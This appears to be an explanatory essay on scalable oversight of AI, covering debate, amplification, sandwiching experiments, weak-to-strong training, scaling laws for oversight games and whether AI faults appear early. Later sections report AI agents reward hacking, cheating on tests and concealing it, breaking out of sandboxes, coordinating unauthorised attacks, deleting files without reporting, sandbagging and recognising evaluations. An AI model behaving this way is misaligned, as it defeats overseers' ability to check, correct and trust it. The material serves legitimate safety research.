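Christiano's hypothetical overseer can think for as long as the designers like, but an AI can only learn from judgements someone has actually made. If engineers sometimes approve a bridge design that would collapse, an AI that learns to predict their approval will produce some of those designs too. The plan therefore needs a real overseer who can judge a system that may know more than any person. Researchers call the problem of providing such an overseer "scalable oversight".

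Most proposals give a weak judge help from AI. They rely on people often being able to judge work they couldn't have done themselves. For example, someone who can't cook can still tell that a soup is too salty.

### Combining weak judges

Amplification, which combines a person with many copies of the current AI, works only if judgements about the parts of a question add up to a good judgement about the whole.

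*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) summarises an early test in which Saunders and colleagues (2020) split arguments into steps and showed each judge only one. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable. Dai had predicted that breaking tasks into very small pieces would cause this kind of loss. The result is stronger evidence against splitting arguments into tiny pieces than against helping a judge who sees the whole argument. In later research, criticisms written by a model helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed.

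Another way to combine judges uses what each of them can rule out. A cardiologist who can't name a patient's illness may still be sure that it isn't heart disease. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, worked out how to grade an AI using such answers. For each multiple-choice question, they pick one option at random and ask a specialist in that field whether it is correct. If the specialist usually says no, they can estimate the AI's accuracy from how often it avoids the options that specialists have ruled out. With K options, the estimate is:

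accuracy = (K − 1) × share of ruled-out options avoided − (K − 2)

For example, an AI that avoids the ruled-out option on 90 per cent of four-option questions has an estimated accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7. An AI that guesses at random avoids it 75 per cent of the time, which gives 0.25, the correct accuracy for guessing among four options. The method needs more data because ruling out one option reveals less than naming the right one. At 70 per cent accuracy, about 386 questions with one option ruled out give the same precision as 100 with the right option named. Someone must also list the possible answers in advance, which is easier for diagnoses than for bridge designs.

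### Debate between two AIs

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed helping a human judge by having two AIs compete in a debate that one can win only if the other loses. Both AIs answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which gave the most true and useful information.

In one example, two AIs debate where the judge should go on holiday. One suggests Alaska and the other suggests Bali. The first says the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle this last point in dispute, rather than weigh every argument for and against both places.

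The proposal rests on the claim that in such a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, each AI does best by telling the truth as convincingly as it can. Irving and colleagues said that only experiments could show whether the claim holds in a given setting, and they ran a small one with pictures of handwritten digits. Two programs argued over which digit a picture showed, revealing one pixel at a time to a weak image classifier that acted as the judge. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent when it saw six pixels, and from 48.2 to 85.2 per cent when it saw four. The programs could choose misleading pixels but couldn't invent them, so the classifier always had some real evidence. A judge would have no such evidence in a debate about how a coin landed if nobody ever uncovered it.

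### What a simple judge can settle in theory

To study how far debate might extend a judge's abilities, Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. They replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Roughly speaking, such an algorithm stays practical as questions get longer.

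Working alone, this judge can answer the questions in a class called P. If an AI proposes a solution for the judge to check, the judge can also settle the questions in NP, such as whether a huge sudoku has a solution. If two AIs debate for enough rounds and always make the best possible move, the judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer could answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the calculation took. One example is which player would win a turn-limited game of Go if both played perfectly.

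The proof uses the fact that every PSPACE question can be written as a game in which Alice and Bob take turns and the judge checks the final position to see who won. The answer to the question is yes if Alice, who moves first, can win however Bob replies. The debaters play this game.

Counting prime numbers shows how much work a debate can save. Suppose Alice says there are 78,500 primes up to a million, when there are really 78,498. A judge working alone would have to test a million numbers to check her. In a debate, Alice must also say how many of the primes are below 500,000. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half of the range must be wrong too, and her opponent, Bob, points to that half. Alice then splits that half in two, and they repeat the process. After about twenty rounds they are arguing about a single number, which the judge can test. If Alice had told the truth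 throughout, Bob could not have won.

This result depends on generous assumptions. Bob must always know which half contains the mistake, so the theorem gives the debaters unlimited computing power. The judge must never get the final check wrong. Training must also produce debaters that play optimally and compete with each other, although two advanced AIs might do better by cooperating to deceive the judge. Irving and colleagues described the result as an analogy and didn't expect practical AI to solve every problem in PSPACE.

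### Debaters who can't find the flaw

The assumption of unlimited computing power hides a serious weakness in debate. When computing power is limited, a dishonest debater can break an easy question into parts so difficult that nobody can find the false one, even if both debaters know that one part must be false. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) calls this the obfuscated arguments problem and notes that it arose naturally in earlier experiments.

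In their solution, Alice breaks her claim into parts, and Bob gives each part a probability of being true instead of having to find the flaw. Alice then has to pick a part and say whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. If she has hidden the flaw so well that she can't find it either, she can't show that Bob's doubts are unreasonable, so he wins. Bob needs only about as much computing power as Alice.

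But Bob can also defeat some correct arguments by doubting many parts at once. To win, an honest Alice needs a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion isn't overturned by small changes in the probabilities of its parts. If the only practical arguments for a true claim are unstable, the judge will reject the claim. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of stability.

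This guarantee holds on average across many questions, so an AI could still get away with lying about a few. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, designed a version that works for each question separately. In their example, Alice claims that most of the published papers on a topic support her view, and says that two thirds of them do. If she is wrong about the majority, at least a sixth of all the papers must be ones she has misdescribed (the difference between two thirds and one half). Bob picks one of her supposed supporters at random, and the chance that she has misdescribed it is at least:

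(1/6) ÷ (2/3) = 1/4

Sixteen random picks would therefore miss every false one only about 1 per cent of the time, however many papers there are. But if Alice claims that 50 of 99 papers support her, a single mistake could overturn her majority, so Bob would have to check all 50. The rules let Bob object that her argument is too sensitive, and she then loses.

The saving grows when each part is itself split into parts. Suppose Alice's argument has three levels and splits every claim into 99 smaller ones, which gives 970,299 claims at the bottom. If Alice is lying and Bob has at least a one in four chance of picking a false claim at each level, he reaches a false claim at the bottom in at least one run out of 64 on average. Repeating the debate about 293 times would then catch her with 99 per cent probability, and a person would judge only one small claim per run. Li and colleagues proved that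 no other method could do fundamentally better on the same problem unless it uses some knowledge of how people judge claims.

### Judges who make mistakes

Both theories define the person's judgement of the smallest claims as correct. That is reasonable when the claim is that a paper contains a certain sentence, but less so for the philosophical questions that concerned Dai. A whole debate on one of those might depend on a small claim, for example about personal identity, that nearly everyone gets wrong.

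Zhang and colleagues allow for a person who makes mistakes while checking a single AI's argument. The person accepts a claim after it passes enough checks and rejects it as soon as it fails one. Suppose each check passes a false claim half the time and fails a true claim 5 per cent of the time. With five checks, the person accepts about 3 per cent of false claims but also rejects about 23 per cent of true ones. With ten checks, those figures become about 0.1 per cent and 40 per cent. People also get tired, so later checks may be worse than earlier ones.

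Splitting the work into smaller checks helps only if each check becomes easy enough to make up for there being more of them. Researchers would have to measure this for each kind of task, because the theory takes the error rates as given.

### Whether debate helps real judges

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested a simple form of debate on programming problems and logic puzzles with known answers. A stronger model proposed an answer and argued for it, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. In the debates, the stronger model also acted as an independent critic, saying whether it agreed with the answer and why. The judge's score gave equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

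| Task | Stronger model (problems solved alone) | Judge (problems solved alone) | Points the critic added to the judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | +14.0 |
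| Logic | Opus 4.6 (61%) | Opus 4.5 (29%) | +15.7 |

With a simpler prompt, the gain for the first pair was only 7.3 points. The changes for the other two programming pairs were small enough to be due to chance.

The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what it said. In the two pairs that didn't benefit, the critic was no better than the judge at this. Those judges also did much less checking of their own once the critic had spoken, and tended to summarise its opinion as evidence. Where debate helped, it mainly stopped judges from accepting wrong answers. This is useful in training because an AI that is rewarded for wrong answers learns to produce more of them.

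A single criticism provided nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. In theory, debate gets its power from having many rounds, but these experiments give little support to that idea. Perhaps the problems weren't complicated enough to need more rounds. Five pairs of models are also too few to establish a general rule.

The type of judge may matter too. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports the finding in its title, which is encouraging for a plan that relies on human overseers. But some of the AI judges were nearly as capable as the debaters, which may partly explain the AI judges' mixed results. The experimenters also assigned the debaters statements to defend, so the experiment didn't show how judges would cope with an AI free to choose the most misleading claim it could defend.

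Debate may not be the best format for every judge. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI consultants worked through their disagreement step by step and tried to reach a consensus. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judge's results by 6.3 per cent on average, but worsened those of two stronger judges by 3.7 and 2.8 per cent. A weak judge may find a consensus easier to follow, though it offers no protection if both consultants make the same mistake.

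### Testing oversight between non-experts and experts

Researchers can't test oversight of a superhuman AI directly, because nobody could mark the results. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a substitute called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task at which a model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and the experts then mark the results. For example, people with no medical training might try to make a chatbot give sound medical advice, and doctors would judge the advice.

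Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simplified version with an answer key in place of the experts. Participants answered multiple-choice exam questions on specialised subjects, and questions about a 5,000-word story they had only five minutes to read. They could chat with an AI assistant as much as they liked.

On the exam questions, people scored 57 per cent alone and 75 per cent with the assistant, whose best score alone was 66 per cent. On the story, people scored 49 per cent alone and 77 per cent with the assistant, which scored 67 per cent alone. The teams' scores were below the estimated expert scores of 90 per cent on the exam questions and 94 per cent on the story.

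The experiment was small. Bowman and colleagues reported results from eight people, after excluding two who did too well without help to count as non-experts. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which a real overseer never would. They sometimes confidently accepted a false claim because the assistant made it sound plausible.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data and found a less encouraging explanation for some of the gains. On the exam questions, people may have done well simply by answering when they knew the answer and trusting the assistant when they didn't. Those who sent the assistant more than one message were less likely to answer correctly.

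Suppose people know 43 answers out of 100 and guess among four options on the other 57. They will score about 57, as Bowman's participants did alone. If they instead accept the assistant's answers to those 57 questions, and it is right 57 per cent of the time (its score when asked directly), they will get another 32 or 33 right, for a total of about 75. That is what the participants scored with help. They may not have used this strategy, but it could have given them the same score without their catching any of the assistant's mistakes. Once an AI knew everything its overseer knew, the two using this strategy would do no better than the AI alone.

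### When help makes people too trusting

Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment with harder questions, so that participants could rely less on their own knowledge. They recruited 192 people and gave each person four questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They told participants that the AI was right most of the time but not always. Its own answer was right for three of each person's four questions.

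The participants got about 56 per cent right before talking to the AI and 71 per cent afterwards. They would have scored 75 per cent by always accepting its answer, so their attempts at oversight made the results slightly worse than that. They showed some ability to notice errors. On average, talking to the AI multiplied the odds they gave its answer by about 4.5 when the answer was right and 2.2 when it was wrong. But even wrong answers usually became more convincing.

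Half the participants first read arguments that the AI had written for both possible answers, which resembles a very short debate. They did better than the others when the AI was wrong, but not significantly better overall. In a second experiment, people researched the AI's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. One explanation is confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what we already believe. Someone who expects a chatbot to be right may search for evidence that it is, and will usually find some.

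A person who is 71 per cent accurate might still be useful if their mistakes differ from the AI's. But overseers who score lower than the AI they are checking can't improve it just by correcting its answers, because on average their corrections would make it worse.

### Training a strong model on weak labels

An AI might also learn more from a weak overseer than the overseer knows. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues trained strong models on labels produced by weaker ones, a method called weak-to-strong training, and found that the strong models could outperform the weaker ones. Similarly, a pupil who has read a lot can learn what good spelling means from a teacher's corrections without copying the teacher's misspellings.

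Researchers measure success by the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovers:

share recovered = (trained model's score − weak teacher's score) ÷ (strong model's best possible score − weak teacher's score)

Suppose the teacher scores 60 per cent, and the strong model would score 80 per cent if trained on correct labels. If the strong model scores 75 per cent after training on the teacher's labels, it has recovered (75 − 60) ÷ (80 − 60) = 0.75 of the gap.

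Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an attempt to improve the method using two small Qwen models. Two human researchers spent seven days on it and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for another five days, or 800 hours in total, and recovered 0.97 of it. In the example above, that improvement would raise the trained model's score from 64.6 to 79.4 per cent. The work cost about $18,000.

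The best method also worked on tasks that the Claude agents hadn't seen, recovering 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in programming. Their second-best method recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made performance in programming worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, it found no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic tested only one idea at that scale, and thought its simple scoring method might partly explain the result.

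Wen, Qiu and colleagues concluded in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that automating this kind of research is already practical. But the agents had an advantage, because a server reported how much of the gap each idea had recovered. Calculating that score requires correct answers, which nobody would have when overseeing a superhuman AI. Some agents also tried to cheat. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer every time. Anthropic caught and disqualified these attempts.

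Weak-to-strong training works well on some small models, but nobody has shown that it works reliably on large ones. It also relies on the teacher's mistakes being hard to learn. If a teacher always approves of confident answers, the strong model can easily learn to sound confident.

### How success changes with the capability gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how an overseer's chances of success fall as the system it oversees becomes more capable. Language models played games in which an overseer, called the Guard, tried to stop an opponent, called Houdini, from evading oversight.

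They rated the models using the Elo system from chess. If the overseer's rating is G and Houdini's is H, the overseer's chance of winning is:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

With equal ratings, the overseer wins half the time. An overseer 400 points behind wins one game in eleven, or about 9 per cent.

Each model had two ratings in each game, one as an overseer and one as Houdini, and a general rating from a website where people compare chatbots' answers. Engels and colleagues expected skill at a game to stay flat while a model is too weak to play, then rise in a straight line with general ability, and level off once the model plays as well as possible. They found this pattern in a simple counting game, then used the same approach to study four oversight games.

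| Game | The overseer's task | Who gains from greater general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the secret killer among a group of players | Both, but the overseer gains more | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose the right answer after hearing two AIs argue | Mainly the overseer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault that another model has hidden in a program | Mainly Houdini | 10.0% |
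| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | Mainly the overseer | 9.4% |

At a 400-point gap, a judge who listens to the debate is estimated to be less than two percentage points more accurate than one who tosses a coin, who would be right 50 per cent of the time. Debate's figure is still much higher than the others. All four figures are extrapolations, because the general ratings of the 14 models spanned only 274 points.

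The games were simpler than real oversight. In the programming game, more capable models won more often because they were better at inserting a fault that worked, not because they hid it better. Many of the faults would have been obvious to a person. In the escape game, the models only described what they would do, and a model that tells a convincing story about manipulating a guard might not be able to manipulate a real one.

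### A chain of small steps

Christiano planned to avoid large gaps between overseer and system by having each AI help to oversee a slightly better successor. Engels and colleagues calculated when such a chain would work. Each step is safer when it is smaller, but smaller steps mean more of them, and every one has to succeed.

Suppose the final system is 1,200 points more capable than the first overseer, an overseer beats an equally capable opponent 99 per cent of the time, and each extra point of general ability adds one point to either side's rating in the game. Overseeing the final system in a single step would then have only a 9 per cent chance of success. With four steps of 300 points, each step would have about a 95 per cent chance of succeeding, and the whole chain would have an 80 per cent chance. Seven steps would be best, at 83 per cent. With twenty steps, the chance would fall to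 75 per cent, because the extra chances to fail would outweigh the benefit of smaller gaps.

A chain of overseers doesn't help if overseeing is no easier than evading oversight. If equally capable opponents each win half the time, an overseer has a 9 per cent chance of successfully overseeing a system 400 Elo points stronger, while a chain with two steps of 200 points has only a 6 per cent chance of succeeding at both. Christiano's plan therefore needs tasks on which the overseer has a clear advantage over an equally capable AI. Researchers can look for that advantage now, using pairs of models that are both safe to study.

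Even the best chain in this example fails 17 per cent of the time. If developers had to repeat it for each major generation of AI, and a single failure meant permanently losing control, they would have less than a 50 per cent chance of still being in control after the fourth generation. The calculation assumes that the steps are independent. In practice, an AI that evaded its overseer could help the next one do the same, or developers might discover the failure in time to correct it.

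### Use by AI companies

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield wrote in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) that there was no documented case of a frontier AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production. They argue that the amount of AI output will overwhelm human overseers long before the output becomes too difficult for experts to understand, and they propose that auditors check whether people understand the work AI does for them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least three quarters of their new code, and one OpenAI researcher admitted, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

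Developers often train models on ratings from other models, though usually without a debate or any guarantee that the ratings are right. Li and colleagues, also writing in October 2026, point to a closer case in mathematics, where large-scale training has used one model to criticise a proof and another to criticise that criticism.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes such a system, built by the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its developers trained a verifier to find faults in proofs and added another check for faults the verifier had invented. They rewarded a proof-writing model for finding and fixing problems in its own work before submitting it. As the proofs became harder to check, the developers used more computing power for verification and improved the verifier with the results, without human labels. Whether this counts as an exception to Bodkin's statement depends on how broadly one defines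 a scalable oversight protocol, since no human judge hears two sides and decides between them. Mathematics also suits the method especially well, because mathematicians can usually agree that a proof has a gap once someone points it out.

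## Whether faults show before they can do serious harm

Overseers who miss some of an AI's mistakes can still keep it safe if its serious faults first appear in minor ways, because they can then fix those faults before they do serious harm. Christiano thought the builders of an AI would usually get such warnings, while Dai thought the worst faults might appear only once the AI was strong enough to act on them.

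### Noticing a flaw before using it

In discussing the superintelligent alien, Christiano expected a more limited version of the servant to notice a flaw in the alien's safeguards before anyone could exploit it. That version might be less clever or have less time to think. It might have a weaker means of influencing the world, such as answering only yes or no, or the alien might treat it with more suspicion. If any of these versions foresees the problem and explains it, the alien can fix it.

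For example, a new bank clerk may notice in the first week that one person can both approve and send a payment. Using this flaw to steal money without getting caught would take far more knowledge of the bank. If the clerk tells the manager, the bank can change its rules before anyone learns enough to steal from it.

Christiano wasn't sure he had ever seen a flaw that nobody could notice in advance, though he admitted this was not very reassuring. Sometimes noticing a flaw takes the same ability as exploiting it, as when anyone who works out a safe's combination can open it straight away. Even then, a more limited channel helps, because someone who works out the combination over the telephone can't reach the safe.

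Christiano also thought the AI servant would only ever be slightly cleverer than the designers of the system that controls it, because it can help improve the safeguards before anyone makes it cleverer. This wouldn't work if improving the safeguards were a large part of the difficulty of making the servant cleverer, but he considered that far-fetched.

### Agent Y and agent Z

Christiano tested his argument on a deliberately bad case. In it, agent Z's answers appear on a computer with a bug that lets a malicious answer take over the computer and give Z a high score. The easiest way for Z to do this also releases a new program as clever as Z and as destructive as possible.

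Agent Y, Z's predecessor, is nearly as clever as Z and helped to design the system, so it can probably spot the bug while people can still fix it. Another agent as clever as Z can inspect Z's answers and report only whether each one is a possible exploit, which gives it little opportunity to do harm itself. Similar agents can also help to protect the computer. If the destructive program gets out anyway, there will be many other AIs that are almost as clever and still under control, and Christiano expected them to contain it before it did much damage.

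On this view, an AI can cause a catastrophe only if it is much more powerful than everything that might stop it. Z would have that advantage over a human guarding it alone, but not over a human with Y's help.

Developers already rely on parts of this argument. They typically use one advanced AI agent to review another's actions and written reasoning, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models before their release. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) cites the company's experience with earlier models as one reason to think that its newer models have no severe hidden faults. The report adds that this reasoning could be wrong if a model's abilities and tendencies change suddenly as developers make it larger, or if models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

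### Why a cleverer agent should make fewer mistakes

Christiano argued that if the servant is trying to earn high ratings, causing a disaster is a mistake by its own standards, because the alien would rate the disaster very badly. A more intelligent servant should make fewer such mistakes. He acknowledged that the task might also become harder, since a smarter servant's plans would face closer scrutiny and smarter counterproposals, but he saw no reason to expect more catastrophic errors.

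Suppose an AI runs a power grid and can save money by closing a backup station, at a small risk of a month-long blackout. It could keep the station open and explain the risk to its overseers, who would presumably prefer a slightly higher bill. If it closes the station anyway, Christiano argued, at least one of these conditions must hold:

1. The overseers can't detect the danger when they evaluate the decision.
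2. Closing the station really is the better choice by the overseers' considered judgement.
3. The overseers reject a correct argument for keeping it open.
4. The argument for caution is wrong, or the AI doesn't recognise it.

Christiano thought that undetected dangers and overseers who reject good arguments would cause more obvious problems for his scheme, and that researchers should study those problems anyway. He later added that the overseers only have to prefer cautious plans in general once the AI has explained that something might go terribly wrong, and don't have to detect the particular danger.

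A smarter AI is more likely to recognise a good argument for caution and can explain it better. But its plans are also harder to evaluate, so its overseers are more likely to miss a danger.

Christiano guessed that caution would add an overhead of about 1 per cent, which Dai thought was far too low. If an AI invents an improvement to itself, a careful overseer will want to understand the improvement and why it is safe. Producing that explanation and waiting for the overseer to absorb it could take more time and effort than inventing the improvement, and a careless competitor would skip both steps.

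### A servant that trusts itself too soon

Dai's servant shows how an agent can improve steadily and still cause its first disaster late. The servant stops consulting the alien because it thinks it understands the alien well enough. Suppose the alien rewards caution with the same ratings Maria uses, so the servant acts alone only when it is more than 98 per cent sure of what the alien wants.

| Version of the servant | How often it is right | How sure it is | What it does | Disasters |
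|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 80% | Asks | None |
| Second | 88% | 90% | Asks | None |
| Third | 93% | 97% | Asks | None |
| Fourth | 95% | 99% | Acts alone | 1 decision in 20 |

The servant's judgement improves with every version, as Christiano expected. But the early versions' mistakes do no harm because the alien corrects them. Only the fourth version, which is the best, acts on its mistakes, so anyone counting disasters would find none before it.

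The alien can still detect the fault earlier by having the third version write down its prediction before asking each question. Over 200 questions, that version would expect to be wrong six times but would be wrong about 14 times, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. This supports Christiano's claim that a weaker version can reveal a flaw, though here the alien has to find the flaw itself because the servant doesn't know it is overconfident.

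The check works only for questions the alien can answer. Dai worried about fine points of the alien's values and philosophical views, and the alien may have no settled answer on those to compare with the prediction.

Dai would have been very reluctant to give a black-box design superhuman abilities, even if developers had fixed every problem they found at lower levels of computing power. Dai thought only time pressure could justify it. Christiano agreed in a sense, saying that without time pressure, the safest course would be for unaided humans to think for a very long time before using any AI.

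### If agent Y defects too

The whole argument depends on Y being willing to help. If Y would rather let Z succeed, people lose both their best source of warnings and their best defence. Christiano called this the crux, and Dai didn't dispute it.

Christiano conceded that Y would defect in the question-answering design, but he saw no reason why it would in his reinforcement learner. That learner tries to do well in each episode separately, so if people reward Y for finding a bug, Y gains by reporting it and has nothing to gain from Z's success. He thought an AI with fixed, built-in goals would be much more dangerous, because a mistake in those goals would generally lead to a treacherous turn. Dai offered no specific reason for Y to defect, but he distrusted theoretical arguments that a failure involving so much computing power would be harmless.

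*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on how AI agents react to misbehaviour by other agents like them. The 20,111 agents, built from six advanced models, worked in teams with a shared record of past submissions. When the record was empty and the agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would count, 33 per cent cheated. Of those who saw that a teammate's cheat had succeeded, 94 per cent cheated. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 per cent cheated.

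These figures suggest that several agents may provide less protection than people often assume, because an agent that sees others cheat successfully is more likely to cheat too. Suppose five agents work one after another, and the first has a 33 per cent chance of cheating. If the other four each have the same chance, independently, the chance that all five cheat is about 0.4 per cent. If each of the four instead sees the previous cheats succeed and has a 94 per cent chance of joining in, it is 0.33 × 0.94⁴, or about 26 per cent.

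The cheating also carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where 70 per cent of the agents that had earlier seen cheating succeed cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

Vaid studied teammates with the same task, whereas Christiano's Y would earn its reward for catching Z. The experiments therefore show that bad behaviour can spread between similar agents, without showing that a well-rewarded inspector would join in. A real case in 2026 went further than copying. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents used a shared message board, which nobody had authorised, to coordinate an attack on the AI company Hugging Face over several days.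 (METR is a non-profit organisation that evaluates advanced models.)

Y also has to explain honestly what it knows. AISI checked five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). A model that conceals its own cheating may not reliably report another model's. An inspector that looks only at Z's work would have less reason to lie, but it and Z might share a habit that neither reports.

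Y could also hide how capable it is, which would make Z seem a larger step than it was. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a summary of AISI's 2025 findings by the law firm CMS, reports that models could sometimes underperform strategically when researchers prompted them to, but that AISI had not yet found evidence of a model attempting this spontaneously.

None of these results is a treacherous turn in the strict sense, because the agents misbehaved while people could still catch them. That fits Christiano's expectation that faults show early. But observers would also see only early failures if some other models would misbehave only once people could no longer catch them.

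### Unsafe behaviour across generations

If greater ability made models steadily more dangerous, each new generation should misbehave more than the last. Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach, and recorded how often different Claude models used credentials or files from outside it. According to Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5 did so in 39 per cent of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3 per cent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent.

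The models that misbehaved less were also more capable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reports that the model matched or beat Mythos 5 on the company's cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that Opus 5.5 matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on many tests. METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

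OpenAI's models moved in the opposite direction in a different test. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, AISI placed it in simulated cybersecurity evaluations and watched for attacks on targets outside the task. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model made such attacks more often than the older GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. To see what the model would attempt without the filters that normally block this activity, AISI had turned them off.

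*You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an older experiment that supports the same conclusion. Palisade Research, an AI safety group, told models to win at chess against a program they couldn't beat. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 36 per cent of its 123 games, and the later o3 cheated in 88 per cent.

Gray Swan, an AI security company, publishes the widest comparison between developers in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. It measured how often agents built on 20 models cheated in 25 ordinary work scenarios. In one example of cheating, described in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

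| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table may be due to chance. For example, Opus 5.5's true rate could plausibly be from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. But chance can't explain the gap between the top and the bottom. Within Anthropic and Google, newer models generally cheated less. The rates also differ greatly between models released at about the same time. Gray Swan's reports on Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Gemini 4 Neon are dated six days apart, yet Hydrogen cheated more than twice as often.

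These results don't support a general trend with capability. More capable models did better in two Anthropic comparisons but worse in the OpenAI chess and cybersecurity comparisons. Developers also change their training methods between models, so even a clear trend within one company wouldn't show the effect of capability alone. The large differences between developers suggest that training matters a great deal.

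How often a fault shows also depends on the test. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that the security firm Dreadnode examined 1,518 attempts by 22 models at cybersecurity tasks and caught all but one model cheating. Cheating accounted for 37.1 per cent of the successful attempts under ordinary instructions, whereas earlier audits had found it in 0.3 per cent of one set of records and 3.4 per cent of a separate set of successes. Strict warnings reduced the models' tendency to cheat from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, but made four models cheat more. AISI treats its own counts as lower limits because its monitor may miss some cheating.

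A lower rate of misbehaviour also doesn't guarantee less harm. Mythos 5.2 used material from outside the sandbox about a twelfth as often as Mythos 5. If a more capable model could do 20 times as much damage each time, the expected damage would still be greater.

For Christiano's argument, the timing of the failures matters more than the trend. AISI discovered GPT-6 Astra's worse behaviour before OpenAI released the model, and Anthropic could measure Mythos 5's fault and compare later models with it. Both cases fit the pattern he described. Everyday reports fit it too, but they are weaker evidence. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, and an automatic classifier rated 79 per cent as negligible or minor and 3.4 per cent as severe. Nobody has verified the complaints, and most would be minor anyway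 because people mostly give agents minor work.

### Models that suspect a test

All these comparisons assume that models behave in tests roughly as they do elsewhere. That is harder to assume when a model suspects that someone is evaluating it, which is called test awareness. In December 2026, AISI reported that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 had considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96 per cent of runs of one test. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it.

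Considering the possibility isn't the same as believing it or acting on it. A shopkeeper may wonder whether a customer is really an inspector and still treat everyone fairly. Anthropic has tried to measure when suspicion actually affects what a model does, using tools that examine its internal workings. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, collects the company's figures for the share of audits in which awareness of a test shaped one of the model's choices:

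| Model | Audits in which test awareness shaped a choice |
|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

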